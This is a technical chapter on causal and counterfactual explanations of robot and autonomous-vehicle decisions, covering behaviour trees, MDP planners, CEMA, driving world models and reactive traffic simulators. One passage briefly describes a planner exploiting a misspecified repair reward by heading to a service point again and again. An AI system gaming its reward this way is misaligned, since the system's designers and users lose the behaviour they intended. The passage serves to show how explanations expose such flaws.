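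Suppose a is false. L0 fails, so the sequence fails without running L1, and the fallback runs L2. A user asks why L0 failed rather than succeeded. L0's return value has four ancestors in the model: whether the root ran, whether the sequence ran, whether L0 itself ran, and the value of a. Each has only one other possible value, so there are four interventions to try. If the root, the sequence or L0 had not run, L0 would have returned Invalid, which is not the outcome the user asked about. If a had been true, L0 would have returned Success. The only explanation the search gives is therefore that L0 failed because a was false.

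The same model can answer other questions about the tree:

| Question | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Why did L1 not run? | L0 failed; a was false |
| Why did L2 choose its first option and not its second? | b was false before L1's turn; b was false after L1's turn; d was true |
| Why was c false? | a and b were both false |

For the last question, the search has to consider pairs of changes. Making only a true would have left c false because of b, and making only b true would have left c false because of a. The three explanations of L2's choice all depend on b being false, which shows that the list can grow without telling the user much more.

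Some explanations concern steps inside the program. Suppose someone asks why the delivery robot's "drive on" action did not run. The search would return the earlier answers about speed and measured distance, but also "because the stop action succeeded". If the stop action had failed, the fallback would have moved on to its next child, and the robot would have driven on towards the pedestrian. A passer-by has little use for this explanation, but the engineer who wrote the tree would want it.

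Earlier methods for behaviour trees were much more limited. Love and colleagues compare theirs with one by Han and colleagues, which answers "Why are you doing this?" by naming a node higher up in the tree. If L1 were running, it would name the sequence containing L1 but would not mention that a was true. It also cannot explain why something did not happen.

A user can also ask follow-up questions. If the robot ended the exercise because frustration was 0.8, the caregiver can ask why frustration was 0.8 and not 0.7. When the cause lies in the state at the start of a tick, the algorithm continues from the end of the previous tick, so a chain of questions can lead back through the whole recorded episode.

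"Smallest change" means something different here than it did for Wachter and colleagues. Love and colleagues count how many variables change, regardless of how far each one moves. Lowering frustration from 0.8 to 0 counts as one change, just like lowering it to 0.7. If any single change works, however extreme, the search never tests combinations of two slight changes.

### Tests with a planted cause

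Love and colleagues tested whether the search could find causes they had planted. They ran a tree from a default starting state, then changed one variable and ran it again. If the runs differed, they took the first difference and asked why the second run had not done what the first one did. The search passed if its explanations included the changed variable, a measure they call target recovery.

The first experiment used randomly generated trees with two, four or eight leaves and between four and twelve yes-or-no state variables. Of 1,800 comparisons, 1,113 showed no difference in behaviour, so there was nothing to explain. In the other 687, the search always found the planted cause, taking 0.03 seconds on average and never more than 0.4.

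The second test used the memory exercise with a simulated person. The exercise's tree has 33 nodes, 18 of them leaves, and 26 state variables, and together these produce a causal model with 177 variables and 406 links. The default person had attention, reactivity and memory values of 0.8 and no frustration. The researchers changed one of these at a time and compared the results over 50 runs each.

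| Change to the simulated person | Runs with different behaviour | Average time | Average number of explanations | Highest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration raised to 1 | 47 of 50 | 0.71 s | 1.1 | 7 |
| Attention lowered to 0 | 50 of 50 | 0.55 s | 11.2 | 21 |
| Reactivity lowered to 0 | 49 of 50 | 0.08 s | 7.3 | 37 |
| Memory lowered to 0 | 50 of 50 | 0.74 s | 18.6 | 37 |

Behaviour changed in 196 of the 200 runs, and again the search found the planted cause every time, in about half a second on average. Language models with access to the same information found it far less often. The search tried an average of 316 interventions per question. This number would rise steeply if no single change worked and the search had to try pairs, since 177 variables form more than 15,000 pairs and most variables have several values to try.

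The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Love and colleagues built the state model to match the rules that the simulated person follows. The same assumptions therefore generate the behaviour, produce the explanations and determine whether an explanation is correct. When the difference arises within a single tick, success is practically guaranteed. If changing one variable made the two runs differ, then changing it back in an accurate, deterministic model must restore the original behaviour. A failure would have meant a mistake in the algorithm or its code, and 883 successes are good evidence that there is no such mistake. But they don't show whether a state model of a real person or street would be accurate.

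Love and colleagues did not try the harder tests of planting the cause in a physical robot, or giving the search a state model with deliberate errors and counting how many of its explanations are wrong. They also count a cause as found even if it is one of 37 explanations, and have not yet tested whether people can pick out the one they need.

They suggest filters to shorten the list. One would keep a variable only if every other value it could have taken would have produced the foil. This resembles the necessary reasons that Amgoud and Cooper favour, and it would remove the delivery robot's speed from the list. Another would remove situations that rarely occur. The length of the list depends heavily on how many parts of the program use a variable. Only one leaf uses the person's frustration directly, while memory and the variables that depend on it affect five.

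### When the assumed causal model is wrong

The tree's own structure is known exactly, but people supply the declared inputs and outputs and the state model, and they can make mistakes. Love and colleagues use the toy tree to show what happens when something is missing. If the engineer forgets to declare that L1 can change b, the model has no link from L1 to b, and no explanation of b's later value will include L1. If the state model lacks the link from b to d, the search can still give a correct explanation of L2's choice, that d was true, but it can't go on to explain that d was true because b was false.

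If nobody knows which state variables a leaf reads or changes, one can link it to all of them. This avoids leaving out a link, but makes the model much larger and the search slower.

Love and colleagues discuss only missing explanations, but a missing link in the state model can also produce a false explanation. Suppose the delivery robot's sensor reads 0.2 m shorter at 0.8 m/s than at 1.2 m/s, and the model does not link speed to the reading. The search lowers the speed to 0.8 m/s but leaves the reading at 5.2 m, which wrongly implies that the robot would have driven on. The reading would actually have been 5.0 m, below the 5.2 m threshold, so the robot would have stopped.

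A link with the wrong function can do the same. In the memory exercise, the state model makes a person's engagement depend on their confusion. If a real user stays just as engaged when confused, "had you been less confused, I would have repeated the sequence" may be true in the model but false for that user.

Explanations in the same list can deserve very different levels of trust. If an explanation names something that a leaf reads directly, such as the measured distance, the algorithm has checked it by running the robot's own code. An explanation that goes further back, to the true distance or a dirty lens, also relies on the state model, and each additional link adds an assumption that could be wrong. A careful system would show users which parts of an explanation it checked by running the program and which parts it assumed.

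Love and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their method is probably that it does not allow for chance. The search runs the same functions repeatedly and needs them to give the same result for the same inputs. The simulated person's accuracy and response time did include random noise, but the researchers stored the random number generator's seed as a state variable that the search could not change. This kept the noise identical in every recomputation, but a real person has no such seed. The researchers suggest replacing fixed values with probability distributions, but have not yet done this.

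### Explaining a planner through its goals and expectations

The rules in a behaviour tree are written by hand. For some other robots, an engineer specifies how much each goal is worth and how each action is likely to turn out, and a planning program computes the best action for every situation. If such a robot turns left, the reason may be its position, but it may also be that a goal on the left is worth more or that turning right rarely works. An explanation derived from a behaviour tree can't include such values or probabilities unless an engineer put them in the tree.

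The usual mathematical description of such a planning problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a finite set S of states, each of which is a combination of state factors, such as position and time until the next breakdown;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the immediate reward expected when that happens;
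- a probability for each state that the process starts there;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

The solution is a policy that chooses the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards in every state. That total is the value of the state, V(s), and for the best policy it satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

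The value of a state is the reward the robot can expect from taking the best action, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next state.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) turns this calculation into a causal model. It extends a method that the same four researchers introduced in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022). They use two models. The first keeps the policy fixed and links the state factors to the action, so one can ask what the robot would have done in a different situation. The second keeps the situation fixed and treats the rewards, transition probabilities and values as variables, so one can change a reward, recompute the values and see whether the robot would have chosen differently. In this second model, the value of a distant future state affects the values of the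 states before it, and eventually the choice the robot makes now.

Their example is a robot on a grid with four goals. At a certain square it can turn left or right, but it doesn't fully control where it ends up. Turning left leads towards goal 1 with a probability of 0.4 and goal 2 with a probability of 0.6. Turning right nearly always leads towards goal 3, and only one time in a hundred towards goal 4. The goals are worth 80, −50, −40 and 100. The robot turns left. A rough calculation, leaving out discounting and the small cost of each step, shows why:

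| Change | Expected reward, left | Expected reward, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −38.6 | left |
| Goal 1 lowered from 80 to −100 | −70 | −38.6 | right |
| Goal 2 lowered from −50 to −100 | −28 | −38.6 | left |
| Goal 3 raised from −40 to 100 | 2 | 100 | right |

This agrees with Nashed and colleagues' result that the rewards of goals 1 and 3 caused the choice and those of goals 2 and 4 did not. Goal 4's reward is already at the maximum of 100, and lowering it would only make turning right less attractive. The result for goal 2 depends on the researchers' decision to allow only rewards between −100 and 100. If they had also allowed −150, goal 2 would have been a cause as well, because at that value turning left would have had an expected reward of −58 and the robot would have turned right.

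In another version of the example, goals 1 and 2 are both worth 80, goal 3 is worth 70 and goal 4 is worth 100. Turning left brings 80 whatever happens, while turning right brings about 70.3 on average. The only transition probability that caused the robot to turn left is the 1 per cent chance of reaching goal 4 by turning right. If that chance had been above about a third, the robot would have turned right.

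These explanations can also expose a mistake in the robot's objective. In one scenario, the engineers gave the robot a small positive reward for repairs. Goal 1's reward was then no longer a cause of turning left, because the robot was heading for a service point rather than a goal, so that it could collect the repair reward repeatedly.

### What counts as a cause

Love and colleagues look for changes that bring about the foil. Nashed and colleagues use a definition of cause by Halpern and Pearl. Roughly, a variable's value is a cause of the decision if some set of changes to other variables meets two conditions. First, once those changes are made, altering the variable changes the decision. Second, if the variable keeps its actual value, making all or only some of those changes leaves the decision the same. A cause's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that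 had to change.

The difference shows up in the toy tree, where c was false because a and b were both false. Love and colleagues' search returns a single explanation that names both. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, a is a cause on its own, because if b had been true, a would have determined the value of c. One other variable had to change, so a has responsibility 1/2, and so does b. This definition gives the user a ranking of individual causes, but "because a was false, with responsibility 1/2" could easily mislead someone into thinking that changing a alone would have been enough to make c true.

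Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, MeanRESP, tries many alternative values and averages the resulting scores. In the first version of the grid example, goal 3 scores 0.55 and goal 1 scores 0.30. These scores, which are not probabilities, depend on how many of the permitted alternative values would have changed the decision, and therefore on the range of values someone chose to permit. The researchers also describe several ways to calculate the average and see no principled reason to prefer one.

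The exact calculation works for planning problems with a limited number of steps, once the researchers divide rewards and probabilities into discrete values. The model of state factors has no such limit on steps, as long as the factors are discrete. For larger problems, one can ignore the distant future or test a random sample of alternatives. Nashed and colleagues prove that sampling never labels something a cause that isn't one by their definition, though it can miss causes. The chance of missing a cause with true score ρ in n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For a score of 0.30, that is about 3 per cent after ten samples. For a score of 0.01, it could still be 37 per cent after a hundred, so sampling is most likely to miss weak causes.

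### What the two approaches need and guarantee

| | Behaviour trees (Love and colleagues) | Planners (Nashed and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What one must know | The tree, what each leaf reads and changes, and a state model | The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor |
| What one needs from the record | Every change of state and node result up to the decision | The state in which the robot decided |
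| What an explanation can name | State variables, node results and earlier decisions | State factors, rewards, transition probabilities and values of future states |
| What the method guarantees | All explanations that change the fewest variables, if the model is right and nothing is random | All causes under the chosen definition for small enough problems; with sampling, some may be missing but none are false |

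Both guarantees are relative to a model. Love and colleagues' state model is added to the robot's program and describes how someone believes the world works, whereas a planner's program already contains such beliefs. The grid robot turned left because its planner used a 1 per cent chance of reaching goal 4. If the real chance is 50 per cent, that figure is wrong, but the explanation is still faithful because the planner used the figure to make the decision. An engineer can also learn from the explanation which number to correct.

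This advantage depends on having access to the planner's calculation. If the robot stopped planning early to save time, its action may differ from the one the equation gives, and explaining it would require repeating the same shortened calculation. If the policy is a neural network, the rewards and probabilities behind it no longer appear in the program that chooses the action. Nashed and colleagues can still change the state factors, but they cannot meaningfully ask what the network would have done with different rewards.

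Their method also cannot explain outcomes. Suppose the grid robot turns left and ends up on the way to goal 2. The planner's calculation includes both possible results of turning left and their probabilities, but it does not explain why this one occurred. Explaining that requires a causal model of the environment. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes such a model, in which a hidden noise variable helps to determine where each action leads. One can infer likely values of the noise from the state, action and next state in the record, then use them to estimate where a different action would have led.

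## What does simulating the episode again show?

The memory exercise involved one robot and one person, so somebody could write a state model for it. Traffic is much harder to model because whether a car changes lanes depends on what several other drivers are doing, where they are going and how they respond to one another, and the relevant vehicles change from second to second. An investigator can instead use a simulator, which takes the positions and speeds of all the vehicles at some moment and generates what they do next.

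A simulator can return to a moment before the decision and run the episode again from there. What the new run shows depends on how much of the recorded episode is kept. Re-simulation samples everything after that moment again, while replay keeps the recorded events except for the stated change and its consequences.

### Ranking causes across many continuations

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain a driverless car's decisions by simulating the episode again. Their method, CEMA, needs only a probabilistic forward model, a program that can generate many possible continuations of a situation, the likelier ones more often. It does not need a causal model that lists which variable depends on which. They argue that such a model would soon grow too large in traffic and that someone would have to keep rebuilding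 it.

In their main example, another car moves into the driverless car's lane just in front of it and slows down to turn right at a junction. The driverless car changes to the left lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA then goes through these steps:

1. **Identify the action.** It notes what the passenger is asking about (the lane change) and when this began. Gyevnar and colleagues wrote these descriptions by hand, so that they could test the search for causes without also testing the understanding of language.
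2. **Roll back.** It cuts the record off at an earlier moment, τ, and discards everything after that, including the lane change.
3. **Continue.** It has the forward model generate K continuations from τ. K was 100 in the main tests.
4. **Label.** For each continuation, it records whether the car changed lanes (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and how well the car did. This second part is a list of rewards for travel time, smoothness, avoiding collisions and reaching the destination.
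5. **Rank.** It calculates how strongly each possible cause goes with the lane change across the continuations.

The last step can produce two kinds of reason. A goal-based reason, which Gyevnar and colleagues call teleological, says what the car gained by its action. For each reward rᵢ, CEMA compares the average in continuations with the lane change to the average in those without it:

wᵢ = E[rᵢ | y = 1] − E[rᵢ | y = 0]

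The reward with the largest difference, in either direction, comes first. In the example this is travel time, and CEMA tells the passenger that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal.

A mechanism-based reason explains the action by what other vehicles did. CEMA describes each vehicle's behaviour with yes-or-no features, such as whether it slowed down, whether it was slower than the driverless car and whether it turned right. It then fits a logistic regression, a formula that predicts how likely the lane change is by adding up a weight for each feature. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. If the passenger asks why changing lanes was faster, CEMA answers that the other car will be slower. If the passenger asks why again, it answers that the other car will decelerate and turn right.

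CEMA does this separately for the time before the lane change began and the time after, because the same behaviour can encourage a lane change at one moment and discourage it at another, and the two effects could cancel out in a single average. In the example, the other car's move into the lane matters before the lane change began, and its slowing down matters after.

How far CEMA rolls back also depends on the kind of reason. For goal-based reasons, it goes back to just before the lane change, because the rewards depend on what the car does from then on. For mechanism-based reasons, it goes back to the start of whatever the car was doing before that, which gives the other vehicles time to behave differently. In the tests, this was between two and five seconds.

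The car in these tests used a planner called IGP2, which predicts where the other vehicles are heading, assigns probabilities to their possible paths and searches for the best series of manoeuvres in response. CEMA also uses these predictions for its forward model. A fixed program turns the top-ranked causes into sentences, because Gyevnar and colleagues worried that a neural text generator would produce false statements. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) later combined such simulations with a language model.

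### What the effect size measures

CEMA's ranking comes from the counterfactual effect size model of Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, which describes how people choose among causes. Lucas also co-authored the CEMA paper. As Gyevnar and colleagues summarise it, the model assumes that people imagine a sample of alternative worlds not too different from the real one, and judge the strength of a cause by how closely it correlates with the outcome across that sample.

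An invented example shows what this adds to a list of changes that would have altered the decision. Suppose a car changes lanes only if the vehicle ahead slows down and the left lane is free, and that 100 continuations turn out like this:

| Vehicle ahead | Left lane | Continuations | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| slows down | free | 38 | yes |
| slows down | blocked | 2 | no |
| keeps its speed | free | 57 | no |
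| keeps its speed | blocked | 3 | no |

In a recorded episode, the car changed lanes when the vehicle ahead slowed down and another lane was free. The car would have stayed in its lane if either condition had been absent, so Love and colleagues' search would return both without ranking them. Across the continuations, however, the lane change has a correlation of 0.96 with the vehicle slowing down but only 0.18 with the free lane. The second correlation is low because a lane is nearly always free. Most passengers would also rather hear about the vehicle ahead.

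The order can change even when the car follows the same rule. On a crowded road, where the left lane is free in only 10 of 100 continuations and the vehicle ahead still slows down in 40, the free lane has a correlation of 0.61 and the slowing vehicle 0.25. This assumes that the two are independent, so that both happen in four continuations. An effect size therefore depends on both the car's policy and how often each circumstance occurs in the forward model.

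### Does CEMA find the right causes?

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenarios from the paper that introduced IGP2. That paper gives an expert explanation of the car's behaviour in each scenario. One is the lane change. In the others, the car enters a junction, a roundabout and a main road earlier than a passenger might expect, because it has inferred what another driver intends. On the main road, for example, a driver stops with nothing in the way, which makes sense only if the driver is letting the car in.

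The causes CEMA identified agreed with the expert explanations in all four scenarios, and still did after the researchers added irrelevant traffic. In the lane-change scenario with 20 vehicles, CEMA identified the same main causes as before, even though most of the 180 features it had to choose from had no influence on the car.

The researchers also checked how much the results depend on the number of continuations. They tried sample sizes from 5 to 100 and drew 50 random samples of each size. CEMA identified the causes even with few continuations, and the weights became clearer as the number grew.

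Another test made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour deliberately worse. If IGP2 gives one of d possible paths a probability of θᵢ, the researchers replace it with

φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

Suppose a vehicle has three possible paths with probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent. With α = 0.1, the value in the main tests, these become about 83, 8.5 and 8.5 per cent, so that unlikely paths turn up in the sample. With α = 31.62, the highest value tested, all three are close to a third, so the forward model hardly predicts anything. The weights in the explanations fluctuated around the same values.

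This helps when predictions are poor, but it seems at odds with the effect size model. On the crowded road, the order of the causes changed because one circumstance had become rarer. If CEMA's weights barely respond to such probabilities, they may not reproduce this part of human judgement. The likely reason for the weak response is that the weights come from a logistic regression. They measure how much a feature's presence changes the odds of a lane change, which depends much less than a correlation does on how often the feature is present.

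The evidence that CEMA finds the right causes is also weaker than it is for behaviour trees. Love and colleagues tested their search against planted causes, while Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA with experts' accounts of four scenarios. The experts knew the planner well because they had built it, but two of them, Balint Gyevnar and Stefano Albrecht, are also among CEMA's authors.

A feature can also correlate with a decision because the decision caused it. One of CEMA's explanations for the lane change is that the other car "is slower than us". But a car that has moved into a free lane can speed up, which makes the other car slower by comparison. The feature would then correlate with the lane change even if it did not cause it. CEMA's ranking can include such consequences because it covers the time after the decision as well as before it. To rule this out, one could set the other car's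 own speed in the simulation and see whether the lane change still happens.

### Asking a video model what the camera would have seen

CEMA deals with a decision question, and its continuations consist of positions and speeds. Many developers now also simulate traffic with driving world models, which are neural networks that generate video of a drive. Such a model takes recent images from a car's camera and a path for the car to follow, and produces the images the camera might record along that path. Developers use these videos to test and train driving software.

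Given a path that the car did not take, such a model seems to answer an outcome question, such as what the camera would have recorded had the car accelerated. Several developers describe their models this way. Vista's developers, for instance, claim that it has a "counterfactual reasoning ability".

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models generate a plausible future, which may not be what would have happened in the recorded episode. In its example, a driverless car is approaching an intersection. About a second and a half into the video, a red car comes out of a side street. The investigator wants to know what the camera would have recorded if the driverless car had accelerated at that point. The red car would still have come out, because its driver had no time to react to the acceleration. But the world model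 receives only the new path and the video up to that point, neither of which reveals the red car, so it may well generate a convincing video of an empty intersection.

Zhang and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. H is the shared history, meaning the video and motion up to the moment when the new path begins. F⁺ is the factual continuation, the video of what followed. The new path is a′, and Y is the video that one wants to know about. What the world model computes, which they call direct prediction, is

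p(Y | H, a′)

What the investigator asked for is

p(Y_{a′} | H, F⁺)

The subscript marks Y as the video that would have followed from a′ in this episode, where the car really did something else. The difference is easier to see with one more variable, w, for the state of the world, including whether a car is waiting in the side street and when it will pull out:

direct prediction: p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H) dw

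counterfactual prediction: p(Y_{a′} | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H, F⁺) dw

Both formulas average over possible worlds. They treat the new path in the same way and differ only in the last factor, the probability of each world. Suppose a car comes out of the side street at one in ten intersections that look like this one. Direct prediction then gives a probability of 0.1 to the worlds with a red car, so at best one video in ten will show it. The counterfactual prediction uses the factual continuation, in which the red car is visible, and gives those worlds a probability of 1. Even if the world model had learned the frequencies perfectly, direct prediction would still leave the red car out nine times in ten.

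Estimating w from everything in the recording is the abduction step of Pearl's procedure. Direct prediction skips this step, so it gives at most an intervention answer. Zhang and colleagues add that it gives even that only if the paths in the training videos carry no information about the world beyond what the history shows. For example, human drivers usually brake hard because of something in the road, so a model trained on their driving might add a hazard when asked for hard braking.

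### Running the same world twice

Researchers cannot check either kind of prediction on a real street, because they never see what would have followed from the other action. Zhang and colleagues therefore used CARLA, a driving simulator in which they could rerun exactly the same world. They combined 72 starting arrangements of the driverless car and one other vehicle with different changes to the car's motion, which gave 186 cases. The other vehicle comes out of a side street in 60 cases, cuts into the car's lane ahead of it in 45, and brakes ahead of it in 81.

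For each case, they recorded three runs:

- **The factual run.** The car follows its original path and the event happens.
- **The counterfactual run, P.** The car accelerates, slows down or stops, and everything else follows the same script as before.
- **The event-free run, U.** The car moves as in P, but the other vehicle never begins its manoeuvre.

P is a replay because only the car's action and its direct consequences differ from the factual run. Every run lasts 2.5 seconds. The first 1.5 seconds are shared history, and the world models have to predict the last second.

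The main score, the recovered fraction, measures whether a predicted video Ŷ looks more like P or like U. A neural network for comparing images gives the similarity s between two videos, and the score is

Δ(Ŷ) = s(Ŷ, P) − s(Ŷ, U)

Rec(Ŷ) = (Δ(Ŷ) − Δ(U)) / (Δ(P) − Δ(U))

A predicted video scores 0 if it is identical to U, as if the event had never happened, and 1 if it is identical to P. A score of 0.5 means the prediction is equally similar to both. Zhang and colleagues used two image networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, to calculate the score for two world models with different designs, Vista and DrivingWorld.

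They also built a method that uses the factual continuation. It estimates the distance to everything in the recorded images, turns the images into a cloud of coloured points in space, and works out how those points would look from the car's new position. The world model then fills in whatever the original camera did not capture. Neither model needed retraining.

| World model | Image network | Recovered fraction, direct prediction | Recovered fraction, with recorded evidence |
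|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | DINOv2 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Vista | CLIP | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| DrivingWorld | DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| DrivingWorld | CLIP | 0.24 | 0.64 |

On average, direct predictions looked more like the world in which the event never happened. Direct prediction fell furthest behind the method with recorded evidence for vehicles coming out of a side street, scoring between 0.23 and 0.29 compared with between 0.67 and 0.75. The gap was narrowest for braking vehicles. These are already visible in the shared history, and accelerating towards one makes it look larger whether or not it brakes.

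Nearly all of the improvement comes from moving the recorded pixels to the new viewpoint. This step alone, with direct prediction filling the remaining gaps, already gave scores between 0.65 and 0.68. Having the world model complete the scene around the evidence mainly made the video look better. The full method took 90 to 108 seconds per case, about twice as long as direct prediction, which is fast enough for an investigation after the event.

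Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the evidence has to come from the right episode. When they took it from a different case with a similar event, the DINOv2 score hardly fell, from 0.66 to 0.62 for Vista and from 0.67 to 0.64 for DrivingWorld. The visual difference from P changed much more when measured with LPIPS, which compares images region by region, rising from 0.225 to 0.564 for Vista and from 0.261 to 0.556 for DrivingWorld.

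The recovered fraction can therefore show whether a prediction contains the right kind of event, but not reliably whether it contains the event from this episode. A vehicle from another day's drive can be almost as convincing as the one that was there. In CARLA, comparing the video with P reveals the mistake, but a real accident has no P, so an investigator has to check which recording the evidence came from.

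The experiment has several limitations. Neither world model had been trained on CARLA's computer-generated images, which may have made their direct predictions worse than they would be on real footage. The changes only alter the car's speed along its original path, so none of the cases involves swerving. Most importantly, the other vehicles follow a script and cannot react to the car. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable for about a second, because human drivers take roughly that long to notice something and respond. Over longer periods, the method would keep recorded behavior that should have changed. For example, a pedestrian who walked on in the recording would also walk on in the prediction, even if the car's slowing down would have made them stop.

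### What fresh continuations leave out of an explanation

Neither paper compares CEMA with driving world models, but the distinction between the two formulas applies to both. CEMA draws its continuations from

p(future states | recorded states up to τ)

Simulating the episode again has the same gap as direct prediction, because nothing that happened after τ affects which continuations the forward model generates. For a question about a decision, the simulation leaves out what happened between τ and the decision, which the car had observed and used to decide.

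Suppose the vehicle ahead of an autonomous car slows down and, a moment later, a pedestrian steps off the kerb on the right. Either event alone would have made the car change lanes. CEMA rolls the record back to before both events and generates 100 continuations. The vehicle ahead slows down in 40 of them and the pedestrian steps out in two. Slowing down correlates strongly with the lane change, so CEMA identifies it as the main cause. The pedestrian would have made the car change lanes even if the vehicle ahead had kept its speed, but a passenger given this explanation would naturally conclude that the car would then have stayed in its lane.

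In this episode, the car would have changed lanes even if the vehicle ahead had been driving at a different speed. A replay would show this by keeping the pedestrian, changing only that vehicle's speed and running the planner again with the same random draws. CEMA has correctly identified what lane changes in such situations typically depend on, but it has not shown what would have happened in this episode.

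The same applies when a passenger asks CEMA directly what would have happened. In the main-road scenario, the passenger asks "What if vehicle 3 went straight?" and CEMA answers that the car would slow down and give way. It finds this answer by sampling alternative continuations and looking for one in which vehicle 3 goes straight. But the forward model also resamples the behaviour of all the other vehicles, so that continuation may differ from the real episode in other ways that matter.

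A defender of CEMA can reply that people also judge causes by considering a range of nearby possibilities, according to Quillien and Lucas, rather than by replaying a single episode. Someone who blames a fire on a dropped match doesn't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed it too, because oxygen is present in almost every possibility that comes to mind. A replay can show that both were necessary but gives no reason to mention only the match. A passenger who wants to know what to expect from the car next time may also learn more from what its decisions typically depend on than from the details of one episode.

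This defends the ranking well but the what-if answers less convincingly, and it depends on how close the possibilities are to what actually happened. In Quillien and Lucas's account, people imagine worlds that are not too different from the real one. CEMA's continuations share the real past up to τ but can differ from the episode in any way afterwards, and the smoothing deliberately makes unlikely behaviour more common. In the example, someone who had seen the pedestrian would probably include the pedestrian in most of the alternatives they imagined.

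One could combine the two kinds of simulation by using replay to find the changes that would have altered the decision in this episode, and then using fresh continuations to decide which of them to mention. In the free-lane example, replay would return both the free lane and the slowing vehicle, and the slowing vehicle would rank first by effect size. In the pedestrian example, replay would show that neither cause was necessary on its own, and the explanation should include this.

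### When other road users react

A replay that keeps everyone else's motion fixed soon becomes unrealistic if the car behaves differently. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 2,636 scenarios from recorded drives and gave the driverless car a different path in each, such as another lane, another turn or the same route at another speed. When the other vehicles simply repeated their recorded motion for eight seconds, the car collided with at least one of them in 83.46 per cent of the scenarios. The researchers deliberately chose paths that would force others to react, so this figure does not measure how often replay fails in ordinary traffic, but cases where others must react are the ones that matter most in an accident investigation.

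Six learned traffic simulators then controlled the other vehicles. With replay, an average of 0.98 vehicles per scenario caused a collision with the car. The learned simulators reduced this to between 0.14 and 0.62. In the more usual kind of test, the average was only about 0.01 to 0.25, because the simulators also control the driverless car and so don't have to predict what it will do next. Most of them had been trained to imitate recorded traffic, and they responded less well to a car that departed from the recording.

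The benchmark counts collisions, departures from the road, wrong-way driving and impossible movements. These are sensible criteria for testing driving software, but they do not measure what a particular driver would have done. A simulator in which everyone brakes in time would score well on these criteria but be useless for finding out whether a distracted driver could have avoided a crash.

Other recent work simulates how nearby vehicles react. *SimScale* (2025) changes the car's path and moves the other vehicles with a driver model, a set of rules that makes them interact with the car. In *ReactDrive*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a driving world model that estimates how nearby vehicles will respond to the car's new path, then generates 4.8 seconds of matching video.

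Wang and colleagues tested ReactDrive on paths that the car had taken and compared the other vehicles' simulated movements with the recording. On two collections of drives, its average error was 9.6 and 25.5 per cent lower than that of Cosmos3, another world model. They had no recording for paths that the car had not taken, so they asked people which of two videos showed more appropriate reactions. People preferred ReactDrive to its competitors in 96.0 per cent of 623 comparisons. This is strong evidence that the reactions are plausible, but it cannot show that they are faithful, because the participants did not know how those drivers would have reacted.

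ReactDrive also computes its answer from the shared history and the new path, without using what actually happened next. It could therefore show every driver reacting sensibly and still leave out the red car. In *BirdDreams* (2026), the surrounding vehicles respond differently each time the world model runs with a new random seed, even though the starting image, the roads and the car's path stay the same. This variety is useful for testing driving software, but an investigator needs to know which of these futures fits the drivers who were there.

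In the accident from the beginning, a van runs into the back of a braking car. Suppose both were travelling at 15 m/s, with the van 20 m behind, when the car braked at 6 m/s². The van's driver took 1.8 seconds to react and then braked just as hard. The van needed 45.75 m to stop but had only 38.75 m, so it hit the car. Would it still have hit the car if the car had braked at 5 m/s²?

| Van driver's reaction time | Car brakes at | Van needs | Van has | Result |
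|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 s (this driver) | 6 m/s² | 45.75 m | 38.75 m | collision |
| 1.8 s (this driver) | 5 m/s² | 45.75 m | 42.5 m | collision |
| 1.0 s (typical driver) | 6 m/s² | 33.75 m | 38.75 m | no collision |
| 1.0 s (typical driver) | 5 m/s² | 33.75 m | 42.5 m | no collision |

Replaying the van's recorded motion would be unreliable here, because its driver might have responded differently to gentler braking. A simulator with a typical driver also gives the wrong answer, and the error is detectable because the simulator fails to reproduce the actual crash. This suggests a quick check for any reactive simulator, which is to run it first with the car's original action and see whether it reproduces the recorded outcome. If it doesn't, one has to adjust the simulated drivers until they fit the recording before changing what the car does. In this case, that means working out the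 van driver's reaction time from when the van began to brake.

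## What if chance or unrecorded state played a part?

An investigator can work out the van driver's reaction time because the driver eventually braked and the recording shows when. Many hidden factors leave no such trace. If a robot's wheel slips on a wet ramp, the log records the slip, but an investigator can't tell from it whether the wheel would also have slipped on the ramp next to it. Even if the investigator tested both ramps thousands of times and learned exactly how often a wheel slips on each, those probabilities would not determine what would have happened in the one recorded episode.

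### Two buildings with the same statistics

Suppose a robot delivers parcels to a building with two doors, A and B, and has time to try only one door per visit. Over many visits, the robot has found each door open half the time. Today it tried A, which was shut, and took the parcel back to the depot. Would B have been open?

The answer depends on how the caretaker decides which doors to open. Let U be the result of a fair coin that the caretaker tosses in private every morning. Door A is open on heads and shut on tails. In one building, the caretaker opens or shuts both doors together, so door B is also open on heads. In another, the caretaker opens exactly one door each day, so door B is open on tails.

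| Coin | Door A | Door B, first building | Door B, second building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | open | open | shut |
| Tails | shut | shut | open |

Door A was shut today, so the coin came up tails. Door B would therefore also have been shut in the first building, but open in the second. In both buildings, each door is open on half of mornings. Even if the robot chose a door at random for years of deliveries, its log would fit both buildings equally well, because it never records the state of both doors on the same morning.

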